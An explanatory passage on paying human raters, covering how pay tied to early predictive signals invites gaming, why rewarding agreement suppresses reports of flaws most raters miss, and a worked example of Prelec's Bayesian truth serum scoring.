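Paying people according to a prediction can also make the prediction less accurate. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company that finds that activity after seven days predicts activity after 60, and then sends users a notification every seven days. Early activity rises without the same later benefit. Raters whose bonus depended on the test change might similarly favor scripts that are easy to change in that one way. The experts concluded that a company can't validate an index without at least some long experiments, so a scheme based on early signs still needs a sample of 90-day outcomes.

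### Scoring raters against one another

A researcher who has no outcome data can base raters' pay on how their answers compare. The simplest method is to pay for agreement, but this would discourage raters from reporting flaws that cause problems only later. If 86% of raters miss the fifth-column problem, a rater who notices it earns more by not reporting it.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a method that removes this advantage for the majority. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Part of the rater's score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 14% of raters report that script A will need rework, while the typical prediction was 5%. On this part of the score, raters who report the problem earn ln(0.14/0.05), or 1.03, and those who report no problem earn ln(0.86/0.95), or −0.10.

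Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared financial and social incentives for workers who analyzed online content. In a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), they reported that two incentives clearly performed best: Prelec's method and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. The penalty may suit tasks in which most people can find the right answer, but it is a poor choice for finding flaws that most raters miss.

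Prelec's method rewards raters for honestly reporting what they believe, even if they are wrong about the rework. If no rater thinks about suppliers inserting columns, they can all honestly report that script A is fine.
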